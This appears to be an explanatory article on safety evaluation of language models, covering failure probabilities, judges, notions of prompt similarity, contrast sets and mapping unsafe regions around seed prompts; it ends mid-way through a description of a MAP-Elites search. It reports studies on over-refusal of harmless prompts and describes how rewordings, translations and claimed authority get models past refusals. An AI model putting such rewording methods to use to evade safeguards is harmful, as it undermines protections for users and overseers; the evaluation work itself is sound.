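# Mapping Regions of Unsafe Behaviour Around Known Unsafe Prompts

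## Why one unsafe prompt says little about its surroundings

A failure region is a group of similar prompts, each of which often draws unsafe responses from a language model. Evaluators map one by starting from a prompt whose result they already know, called the seed prompt, and testing similar prompts. They do this because most safety tests use only one wording of each request, and a model's behaviour can change with the wording. A model may refuse a harmful request and then comply when it is reworded. It may also respond unsafely to a published test prompt but safely to almost all similar prompts.

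### How a model comes to answer or refuse

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a language model. Software splits this text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. The model writes its response one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A response is therefore a sample, and the same prompt sent twice can produce different answers.

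The temperature setting controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. Anthropic warns that even then, identical inputs may produce different outputs. Outside testers also cannot always set the temperature. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, no longer accepts sampling parameters, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

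Refusals come mostly from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the two main parts of the example responses that teach refusal, a stock statement of non-compliance and a reason for it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three ways of teaching refusal: training the model to imitate example responses, training it to imitate examples that include reasoning about the safety decision, and training it on preferences between responses. The goal was refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components of the network, did not reduce general capability and could be corrected with small edits. No method achieved all three. Training makes refusal more likely on prompts that resemble the examples, but none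 of these methods installs an explicit rule covering every wording of a request, and only measurement can show how far the effect extends.

Two recent developments make refusals harder to interpret. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a newer method, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes as centred on the safety of the output. A model trained this way can give a safe answer without refusing, so counting refusals is a poor way to measure its safety. A refusal may also come from outside the model. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 ships with separate safety classifiers that can decline a request, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers that can block a response while the model is still writing it. Tests of such products measure the model and its classifiers together.

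### The failure probability of a prompt

Since responses vary, the useful question about a single prompt is how often it fails. Answering it requires a judge: a person, a classifier or another language model that labels each response safe or unsafe. The failure probability of a prompt $x$ is then the chance that one sampled response gets the label "unsafe":

$$p(x) = \Pr_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x)}\left[J(x, y) = 1\right]$$

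Here $M(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of responses $y$ that the model gives to $x$ at fixed settings, and $J(x, y) = 1$ when the judge labels the response unsafe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) define the quantity this way in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and call it "query risk". *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls it "elicitation probability", and Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) call it "latent failure probability" in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. Its value may change if the prompt, the model, its settings or the judge changes.

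One test reveals very little about a prompt's failure probability $p$. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the failure rate observed from a single response can only be 0 or 1. If responses are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ of them is $(1 - p)^N$. A prompt that fails one time in ten will therefore pass five tests in a row 59% of the time. Five clean responses rule out only failure probabilities above about 45%, at 95% confidence.

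Broadwater and Broadwater sent 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to the model Qwen 2.5 7B, first five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses was almost the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%. But the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554, and 790 of those 1,554 had produced none in the first run. A short test can give a good estimate of the average rate of unsafe responses over a benchmark and still be wrong about many of its prompts.

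*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models on 876 harmful requests, each asked 20 times, at four temperatures. Responses were labelled as refusal, partial compliance or compliance, and between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, did not get the same label every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time, which is less alarming than the share of changing labels suggests. Requests for copyrighted text, where the harm is debatable, were far less stable than any other category.

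The judge also makes errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) had a model answer 50 unchanged requests 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one "successful" response was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the judge. A judge that only checks for the absence of refusal language can score incoherent text as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,642 human labels, found that automated judges performed only slightly better than chance on responses to adversarial attacks. The labellers saw only responses that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so these were hard cases, and the result is weak evidence about plain refusals. Judges can do much better on ordinary rewordings. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge with a human annotator on 185 responses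 and measured an agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Small judging errors matter most when evaluators look for rare failures. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of the requests when it gave one greedy response, and on 74.0% when one unsafe response among the 10,000 counted as a failure. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm on about 63% of prompts whose 10,000 responses were all safe. The paper lists judge error as a limitation. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which used the same judge with a slightly looser cut-off, human labellers rejected at least a fifth of the attack responses it had flagged. The 74% is therefore better read as an upper estimate, but the low failure rate in single tests is still misleading.

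### An invented example

Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot with one instruction: never reveal how a certain detective novel ends. A response is "unsafe" if it gives the ending away. Suppose also that someone has sampled thousands of responses to each of these wordings and knows its failure probability.

| Wording | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| "How does the book end?" | 0.02 |
| "Please tell me the ending." | 0.01 |
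| "What happens in the last chapter?" | 0.60 |
| "Was it the gardener?" | 0.35 |

A tester who asks "How does the book end?" once will almost certainly see a refusal, and may record that the chatbot is safe on this request. But a customer who asks about the last chapter will learn the ending more often than not. If the tester instead gets the one response in fifty that gives the ending away, they will record that the chatbot is broken here, although the two plainest ways of asking almost never reveal the ending. Even a tester who asks about the last chapter has a 40% chance of missing the problem.

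Sampling one wording many times would correct the estimate for that wording. It would leave the other three rows of the table blank.

### Two kinds of known unsafe prompt

"Known unsafe prompt" can mean two things. It can mean a prompt that has already drawn unsafe behaviour, such as a published test scenario in which a model managing a stock portfolio trades on an illegal tip. The evaluator then starts inside a possible failure region and wants to know how far it extends. It can also mean a harmful request that the model normally refuses, in which case the evaluator wants to know whether any nearby prompts get the model to comply.

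Choosing seeds because they have already failed introduces a selection effect. If an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts once each and every one has a 1% chance of failing, about ten will fail, even though they are no more likely to fail than the rest. The first step is therefore to sample a failed seed again. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work on repeated-sampling attacks in which about 20% of the successes did not recur on resampling. Even when a seed fails reliably, similar prompts can still produce safe responses. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe responses to 18.9% of 370 harmful requests in their original wording, but to only 6.8% when the researchers rephrased them as indirect or hypothetical questions, so the responses to at least 12% of the requests must have changed from unsafe to safe.

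When a model normally refuses the seed prompt, one recurring failure proves that a hole exists, while any number of refusals only limits how common holes can be among the wordings tried. In *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, a talk on work at Google DeepMind, Addepalli reported that GPT-4o complied with none of the original requests from a standard benchmark, but that attacks using related, natural-sounding prompts succeeded more than 90% of the time. This is a historical result for a model that is now old. It also came from a deliberate search, and Addepalli gave no figure in the talk for the share of nearby wordings that fail.

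Zhou and colleagues searched much less. They wrote four alternative forms of each request in advance (a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question) and sent identical texts to five models. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests drew a safe response as originally worded and an unsafe one in at least one other form. No form was the most dangerous for every model. Between 6% and 18% of harmless requests also drew an answer in the original wording and a refusal in another, so part of the effect may be instability that isn't specific to safety.

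Chance could explain such flips, since five tries offer more opportunities to fail than one. The researchers therefore ran everything at temperature 0 and, for two of the models, sent the original wording five times. None of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe, which is good evidence that wording caused the flips in those two models. This may not hold in other set-ups. Larsen used smaller models and three labels instead of two, and found that 5% to 12% of prompts changed label at temperature 0, partly because of judge error.

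The shifts can also be very large. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to defeat safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from about one in a million to 0.19 with the worst rewording. The lower figure was estimated by reweighting responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, because 10,000 direct samples were too few to measure it. Direct sampling did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produce failures.

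### Who needs to know, and how they find out

A developer who has fixed a reported failure needs to know what the fix covers. If the model now refuses the reported prompt, the training may have changed how it handles the request, or only how it handles that exact wording. The developer can find out which by testing neighbouring prompts, since the model would refuse the original in either case.

An evaluator can test only a limited number of prompts and must decide how many wordings of each request to include. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, testing one form of each request found, on average, about 53% of the requests that a model failed in at least one of five forms, and testing three forms found about 85%. These figures are specific to that set of forms, three of which came from the same translation software. Known failures can also help evaluators choose which prompts to test. Broadwater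 and Broadwater ranked the prompts that had passed all five short tests by how many of their 20 nearest neighbours in meaning had failed. For Qwen, the top tenth of that ranking contained 2.3 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth would. The neighbours contained different requests, so the result suggests that failures cluster by subject but does not show how they spread across rewordings of one request.

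An auditor's ranking of models can depend on how many responses the auditor draws per request. Angell and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when they drew few responses, but on more once they had drawn over 1,000 per request. Changing the wording of the requests can also change the ranking. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher unsafe rate than GPT-4o-mini with the original wording (14.9% against 7.6%), but a lower rate in Chinese translation (7.8% against 13.5%).

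Researchers examine the surroundings of a prompt in three ways. The most direct is to write or generate rewordings, sample responses to each and count the failures. The second is to perturb the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens or sentences inside a model) and see when the behaviour changes. The third is to seek a certificate, which is a proof, or a statistical bound with stated confidence, about the model's behaviour over a whole neighbourhood of prompts.

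## What counts as a nearby prompt

All three methods need a neighbourhood, meaning the set of prompts that count as close to the seed and the rule or program that samples from it. Spelling changes produce very different prompts from free rewordings, so a model can fail often in one neighbourhood and almost never in the other. Researchers use five main notions of closeness for text, and a prompt that is close to the seed by one is often not close by another.

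### Five notions of closeness

Edit distance is usually measured as Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, counted in characters, words or tokens. Researchers often divide it by the length of the original, and the result can exceed 100% when the new text is much longer. Jaccard overlap, a related measure, ignores word order and divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

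Synonym substitution keeps each word or replaces it with a synonym from a fixed list, so the neighbourhood is finite and exactly defined. A ten-word sentence with four synonyms for each word has $5^{10}$ versions, or about 9.8 million. Some of these will read oddly or mean something else, because a simple list ignores context. The method also excludes rewordings that change the sentence's structure.

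Cosine similarity compares the embeddings of whole texts. If an embedding model gives text $x$ the embedding $E(x)$, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$\text{sim}(x, x') = \frac{E(x) \cdot E(x')}{\lVert E(x) \rVert \, \lVert E(x') \rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that similarity depends on how the embedding model was trained, so a model that places paraphrases close together will not necessarily place a question close to its correct answer.

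Evaluators can also ask people, or another language model, whether two prompts mean the same thing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) instructs its model judge to check whether two questions could replace each other in the same context, imply the same things, and carry the same assumptions.

Finally, the neighbourhood can be whatever prompts a given program produces from the seed. Angell and colleagues, for example, generated 25 rewordings of each request. Such a program draws each rewording with a definite probability, so the share of the neighbourhood that fails is well defined. But the program may produce prompts that make a different request, so evaluators usually add a filter based on one of the other notions.

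### How the notions disagree on one sentence

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used nine embedding models to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a near-paraphrase and with its negation. The table adds word counts and an invented full rewrite.

| Compared with the original | Word edits | Jaccard overlap | Cosine similarity | Same claim? |
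|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" | 3 | 0.50 | 0.82 to 0.95 | Nearly (human rating 0.96 out of 1) |
| "Polar bear DNA may not help fight obesity" | 1 | 0.88 | 0.93 to 0.97 | No |
| "Genetic material from *Ursus maritimus* might assist in treating excess weight" | 11 | 0 | Not measured | Yes |

The negation is the closest of the three by edit distance and word overlap, and the full rewrite is the furthest. The negation was also closer than the paraphrase under eight of the nine embedding models, and the two tied under the ninth. Defining nearby prompts as single-word swaps from a synonym list would exclude all three sentences, since each is longer than the original.

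Cao found the same weakness across a public dataset of sentence pairs. In about 23% of cases where people had rated two sentences as very similar (0.8 or more), the embedding models placed the first sentence at least as close to its own negation as to the second sentence. The scores also had no common scale across models. One family of embedding models gave similarities between 0.6 and 1 to pairs that people considered almost unrelated, so a radius such as "cosine similarity above 0.8" means little unless the evaluator names the embedding model.

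Much of this happens because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured a word overlap of about 0.72 between instructions and their reversals, and about 0.06 between instructions and faithful full rewrites. Frias then tested a deployed filter meant to catch changes of meaning. It caught none of the 56 changes tested, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", where the two instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

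Embeddings contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best embedding models separated them fairly well, scoring between 0.79 and 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test used only ten pairs per condition, with labels from one annotator. Evaluators also rarely compare texts with equal overlap, and *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that shared words still inflate similarity scores after training designed to improve embeddings.

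A judge that reads both texts together has an advantage. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) found that models recognise sameness of meaning better when they process two texts in one pass than when a program compares separate embeddings. However, Frias tried a small classifier that reads both texts, and its score fell from 0.83 on one set of instructions to 0.53 on a separately written set. Evaluators should therefore test a judge on text from a new source before they rely on it.

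Human raters can also find prompts less similar than embedding scores suggest. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) generated rewordings with an average cosine similarity of 0.93, but annotators gave them an average of 76 out of 100 for asking for the same task. Model judges also differ: in *PTEB* (2025), Gemma 3 27B rated its own paraphrases 4.26 out of 5 for similarity of meaning, while Qwen3 32B rated them 4.52.

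### When two prompts make the same request

In practice, a prompt can count as near the seed if a full answer to it would give the person what the seed asked for and the right response to both prompts is the same. Similar meaning alone is not enough for safety testing. These two conditions become difficult to apply with the bookshop chatbot from the previous section, which must never reveal how a novel ends. The seed is "How does the book end?"

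"Is the ending suitable for a ten-year-old?" is a softened request. The chatbot can answer it without giving anything away, so an answer is not a failure. Rewording programs can easily produce such requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses instructions with three levels: keep every entity, event and action in the original; drop one of them; or drop as many as desired. Only the first level produces rewordings in the strict sense. If the dropped element is the one that made the request harmful, the chatbot should answer the new request, and a judge who counts that answer as unsafe will overstate the failure rate.

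Softening a request can also make a model look safer. If some of the indirect questions that Zhou and colleagues put to DeepSeek-V3 asked for less than the original requests, part of the drop in unsafe responses came from that difference rather than from the indirect wording.

Word choice is a poor guide to which requests are harmful. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) includes prompts about competitive games that use "shoot" and prompts about venture capital that use "liquidate assets". It also pairs prompts that cover the same event but call for different responses, because one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to persuade people.

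A request for general understanding is another hard case. Someone who asks the bookshop chatbot how detective novels usually hide the culprit wants to know about the genre, and a full answer would not reveal this book's ending, so the prompt is a different request and needs its own label. Evaluators should still check the response, because explanations can be harmful too. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 tasks, each in three versions: benign, malicious, and "dual-use", meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Across 20 models, responses were less often safe on all three versions when the task asked for an explanation than when it asked for a plan or procedure.

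The same study sorted responses to the dual-use prompts by type. High-level answers that stayed on the risky topic were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers and 19% for answers that first turned the request into a safer one. These figures come from a model judge that was less accurate on dual-use prompts, where its harm scores differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for a typical individual annotator. The exact rates are uncertain, but the results do not support the idea that a vaguer answer is safe.

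Prompts with added context are even harder to classify. Suppose a customer writes, "I'm translating this novel. How does it end?" If the shop makes an exception for translators, the right response changes and the prompt no longer belongs to the neighbourhood. Otherwise, the prompt is another way of asking for the ending. The evaluator can't tell which is true from the text alone, and so has to decide what the rule is before sampling begins.

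Uppaal and colleagues also generated four paraphrases of each dual-use prompt. On average, a model responded safely to all five wordings in 53% of cases, unsafely to all five in 21%, and with a mixture in 25%. Some of the mixed results may be due to chance, because many of the models ran at their default temperature. Some paraphrases may also have made the intent more clearly harmful or more clearly harmless. Human annotators checked the three main versions of each task but were not asked about the paraphrases.

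### Small edits that should change the answer

A model that refuses everything would pass any test containing only rewordings of a harmful request. To catch this, evaluators also need similar prompts that should get a different response. Researchers call a group of such prompts a contrast set.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start from a test example $x$ and consider every input $x'$ within some distance $\varepsilon$ of it, together with its correct answer $y'$:

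$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

A contrast set is a sample from this collection, usually chosen so that $y'$ differs from the correct answer to $x$. In one example, a sentence correctly states that two dogs face each other in a photograph. Changing "two" to "three", or "dogs" to "cats", makes it false.

The researchers relied on experts who knew each task to make small but meaningful changes, rather than using a formula for the distance $d$. They kept models out of the process so that the examples would not target one model's weaknesses. An adversarial example, by contrast, changes the input so that the model's answer changes but the correct answer stays the same. A reworded harmful request that gets past a model's refusal is an adversarial example in this sense.

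Across ten datasets, the models scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues also reported consistency, the share of sets in which the model got every example right, including the original. On film reviews, the language model BERT scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited reviews, with a consistency of 77.8%. On a reading test that involved arithmetic, another model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, with a consistency of 39.0%. The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets and lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points, so the edited examples were not simply much harder.

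These models are long out of date, but the design is still useful, and OpenSafeIntent applies it to safety with three versions of each task. The design's main limit is still that a perfect score on a few examples proves very little about the rest of the neighbourhood, although an error on a contrast set does prove that the model's decision boundary is in the wrong place.

### ParaGuard: harmless prompts that models refuse

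A model can also refuse one wording of a harmless request and answer another, the opposite of the failure that safety evaluators usually look for. In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) study this with ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 prompts that they built. They sampled 2,000 seed prompts from three public benchmarks of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, then generated five variants of each by changing words or formality, softening or hardening keywords, or rewriting the prompt more freely.

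Each variant had to pass three automatic filters. Its cosine similarity to the seed had to be at least 0.60, to preserve the intent. Its character overlap with the seed could be at most 0.90, to exclude trivial edits. Its combined risk score from three safety classifiers had to lie between 0.30 and 0.70. The first filter is loose, because in Cao's tests negated sentences scored above 0.60 with every general-purpose embedding model. A variant that reversed the request would probably pass. The third filter selects prompts that the classifiers find ambiguous, which suits a study of mistaken refusals but is weak evidence that every prompt is harmless.

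The researchers sent each prompt to a model at temperature 0 and used phrases such as "sorry" to identify refusals. For each refused prompt $r$, they found the five accepted prompts with the most similar embeddings, $\mathcal{N}_5(r)$. They then compared $r$ with each accepted prompt $a$ in three ways:

$$\text{Drift}(a,r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1 - \cos\left(\phi(t_i^a), \phi(t_i^r)\right)\right]$$

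$$\text{ProbShift}(a,r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|p(t_i^a) - p(t_i^r)\right|$$

$$\Delta\text{PPL}(a,r) = \frac{g(a,r) - g_{\min}}{g_{\max} - g_{\min}}$$

Here $t_i^a$ and $t_i^r$ are matching tokens in the two prompts, $m$ is the length of the shorter prompt, $\phi(t)$ is the embedding of a token, and $p(t)$ is the probability that the model gives to a token after the ones before it. PPL is perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text surprising:

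$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i^x)\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in $x$. The gap $g(a,r)$ is the absolute difference between the perplexities of the two prompts, and its smallest and largest values, $g_{\min}$ and $g_{\max}$, rescale it to run from 0 to 1. A weighted sum gives the confusion score of a pair, and the average over the five neighbours gives the confusion index of the refused prompt:

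$$\text{CS}(a,r) = 0.4\,\text{Drift} + 0.1\,\text{ProbShift} + 0.5\,\Delta\text{PPL}, \qquad \text{CI}(r) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{N}_5(r)} \text{CS}(a,r)$$

For a whole model, the Confusion Index is the mean of $\text{CI}(r)$ over all refused prompts, the Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with $\text{CI}(r) \geq 0.75$, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of $\text{CI}(r)$.

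| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.13% | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.92% | 0.029 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% | 0.038 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81% | 0.715 | 20.70% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90% | 0.683 | 2.45% | 0.035 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% | 0.034 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.29% | 0.754 | 41.30% | 0.031 |
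| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.10% | 0.033 |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.70% | 0.030 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, but their Confusion Rates were 40.88% and 0.40%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that the consistency of a model's refusals can't be inferred from its refusal rate. That is plausible, but the size of the gap between the Confusion Rates is misleading. The two models' Confusion Indexes differ by only 0.067, and the cut-off of 0.75 is close to the average for several models, so a small shift in the scores moves many prompts across it.

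A deeper problem is that a high score, which the researchers treat as a sign of contradiction, could equally mean that the refused prompt and its accepted neighbours are different requests. The score rises as their tokens and perplexity differ more, and the search for neighbours covers all accepted prompts, not only variants of the same seed. Counting the seeds for which a model refused some variants and answered others would be a more direct measure, but the paper does not report this count.

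For Mistral 7B, the Confusion Rate was 59.4% (19 of 32) among refused prompts that were close to the seed in both meaning and wording and had low risk scores. It was 27.8% (5 of 18) among refused prompts that were close in meaning but shared few words with the seed and had high risk scores. These samples are too small to support a firm conclusion.

### Comparing an edit with a plain rewording

Evaluators often change one feature of a prompt, such as the asker's job, and attribute any change in the response to that feature, though the new wording alone may be responsible. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the answer. Swapping the gender changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence, which altered a similar share of the tokens,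 changed the answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The useful quantity is therefore the difference between two flip rates, where a flip rate $F$ is the share of prompts whose answer changes:

$$\text{effect beyond rewording} = F_{\text{targeted edit}} - F_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

For a larger model with 70 billion parameters, the flip rates were 7.4% and 6.0%. The difference of 1.4 percentage points was statistically significant, but much smaller than the 7.4% that a test without a baseline would have suggested.

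The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the targeted edit. With Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded tokens increased from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore let a language model try up to 50 times to write a paraphrase that matched the size of each edit. This worked well for small edits. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target, and the rest changed too little.

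The researchers then repeated an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They ran 120 statistical tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models. Only five tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, and all five involved the smaller model and edits that added expressive language. Repeatedly sampling the unchanged prompt was not a sufficient control, because 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than repeated sampling, but 12 of those 14 did not show significantly more change than paraphrasing.

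The method can still detect real effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model's flip rate was 84 percentage points above the paraphrase baseline. Subtle effects need a more sensitive measure than the flip rate. In a test with 4,472 biographies, changing the gender to female consistently lowered a model's relative preference for "professor" over "nurse", but raised the flip rate by only 0.7 points. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning raises the baseline and can hide a real effect. The medical results, based on only 100 cases, therefore do not prove that gender had no influence.

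None of these experiments measured refusals, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose adding a job title to refused requests gets a model to comply with 15% of them, and rewordings of the same size without a job title get it to comply with 14%. The evaluator has then learned little about job titles, and a fix that targets them would leave most of the failures in place.

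## What makes a set of failures a region, and what its size means

A failure region is a group of neighbouring prompts whose failure probabilities all exceed a chosen threshold. Failures found by testing prompts from a neighbourhood may form a region if they lie close together. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* found that many queries have a failure probability above zero but below 1%. Without a threshold, any chance of failure would count, and a region could cover most of a neighbourhood in which failures are extremely rare.

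### Mass, radius, depth and connectedness

Let $Q$ be the rule that draws prompts from the neighbourhood, $p(x)$ the failure probability of prompt $x$, and $\tau$ the failure threshold. The failing prompts are then

$$F_\tau = \{x : p(x) > \tau\}$$

To divide the failing prompts into regions, the evaluator links any two that are within a small distance of each other, such as two word edits. Two failing prompts belong to the same region $R$ if they are linked directly or through other failing prompts.

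The mass of a region is the chance that a prompt drawn from the neighbourhood falls inside it:

$$\text{mass}(R) = \Pr_{x \sim Q}\left[x \in R\right]$$

Adding up the masses of all the regions gives the total mass, $\Pr_{x \sim Q}[p(x) > \tau]$. Mass depends on the sampling rule $Q$ as well as the model. If the program that samples prompts writes mostly polite questions, a region of blunt commands will have little mass.

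The radius is the distance from the seed within which a stated claim holds, so it cannot be interpreted without that claim. For a failing seed, the claim might be "every rewording we tested within three word edits fails", which describes how far the failure extends. For a seed that the model refuses, it might be "at least one rewording within three word edits fails", which describes how close the nearest failure lies. Both have a radius of three, but a single failing rewording among thousands is enough to satisfy the second claim.

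Depth is how far the failure probability rises above the threshold, $p(x) - \tau$. An evaluator can report the maximum or average depth over the region. A shallow region may disappear when someone repeats the measurement.

Connectedness is whether the failing prompts form one region or several. Testers can prove that two clusters are connected by finding failing prompts that link them, but they can rarely prove that the clusters are separate, because an untested wording might link them.

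The distinction between how many inputs fail and how close the failures lie is older than modern language models. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) defines two measures for neural networks in general. Adversarial frequency is how often an input has a failure within a given distance, and adversarial severity is how close the nearest failures are to those inputs. A network can have failures near many inputs but mostly close to the distance limit, or near only a few inputs but very close to them. Adversarial frequency counts the inputs that have any nearby failure, whereas mass counts the failing prompts around one seed.

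Depth and radius are linked if behaviour changes smoothly. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that if a score $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, every point within

$$\frac{f(x) - \tau}{L}$$

of an unsafe point $x$ is also unsafe. A deep failure on a smooth surface must therefore have a wide region around it. Text does not guarantee this smoothness, since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

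### Two hundred rewordings with the same failure rate

Suppose an evaluator writes 200 rewordings of "How does the book end?", sends each one to the bookshop chatbot once, and finds that 12 of the responses give the ending away, a failure rate of 6%. Every rewording might fail 6% of the time, or 12 of them, all asking about the last chapter, might fail every time while the other 188 never do. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but only in the second do the failures form a pocket surrounded by prompts that the chatbot handles safely.

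The difference affects what the shop should do. If 12 similar wordings always fail, the shop can look for what they have in common and fix that. If all 200 fail equally often, the 12 that happened to fail have nothing special in common, and a fix aimed at them would leave the failure rate of the other 188 unchanged.

The evaluator can distinguish the two cases by sending each of the 12 failed rewordings ten more times. If these 12 always fail, all 120 new responses will reveal the ending. If every rewording fails 6% of the time, about seven will, and roughly half of the 12 rewordings will produce no further failures.

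A third possibility is a mixture in which six rewordings fail 90% of the time, ten fail 40% of the time, 26 fail 10% of the time and the remaining 158 never fail. The average failure rate is again 6%. The table gives the total mass in each case.

| Failure threshold | All 200 fail 6% of the time | 12 always fail, 188 never do | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 6% | 21% |
| 20% | 0% | 6% | 8% |
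| 50% | 0% | 6% | 3% |

When all the rewordings fail equally often, the mass drops from 100% to 0% as the threshold passes 6%. The pocket's mass is the same at every threshold in the table. For the mixture, an evaluator could truthfully report a mass of 21% or 3%, depending on the threshold, so a mass reported without its threshold is close to meaningless.

The average does set a limit on the mass:

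$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}\left[p(x) > \tau\right] \le \frac{\text{average failure rate}}{\tau}$$

If the rewordings fail 6% of the time on average, fewer than 12% of them can fail more than half the time. With enough responses to estimate the average well, an evaluator can therefore rule out a large, deep region using only one response per rewording, but can't use the average to show that a small, deep one exists.

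*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* instead fixes the mass above the threshold at $1/n$ and solves for the threshold. It calls this threshold $Q_p(n)$, the failure probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The paper focuses on the highest failure probabilities because they often cause much of the risk when many people use a model. In the mixture above, the six worst rewordings are 3% of the total but cause 45% of the expected failures.

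In practice the evaluator has only an estimate of each probability, with its own confidence interval, and noise can make a pocket appear where there is none. Suppose every rewording fails 6% of the time and the evaluator samples ten responses to each. About four of the 200 rewordings will fail three or more times and appear to exceed a 20% threshold. Sampling those four again would usually show that their failure rates are below it.

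### How *Manifold of Failure* draws its maps

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) try to map regions across a model's whole range of behaviour rather than around one seed. They place each prompt on a square using two scores from 0 to 1, both assigned by a language model. The first score measures how indirect the request is, from a plain question to a metaphor or hypothetical scenario. The second measures how much authority the writer claims, from none to that of an administrator. They divide the square into a 25 by 25 grid of 625 cells.

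This idea of closeness is very different from those in the previous section. Two prompts in the same cell have a similar style, but one might concern fraud and the other privacy. A region on this map is therefore a range of styles in which the search found failures, and it need not contain several wordings of any one request.

The researchers fill the grid with MAP-Elites, a search method that looks for the best example of each of many types instead of one best example overall. It works as follows:

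1. Score 100 starting prompts that cover a range of harms, and place each in its cell.
2. Pick a stored prompt and alter it. Half of the alterations move the prompt along one of the two axes, and the others include paraphrasing it, replacing names or nouns, and combining it with another stored prompt.
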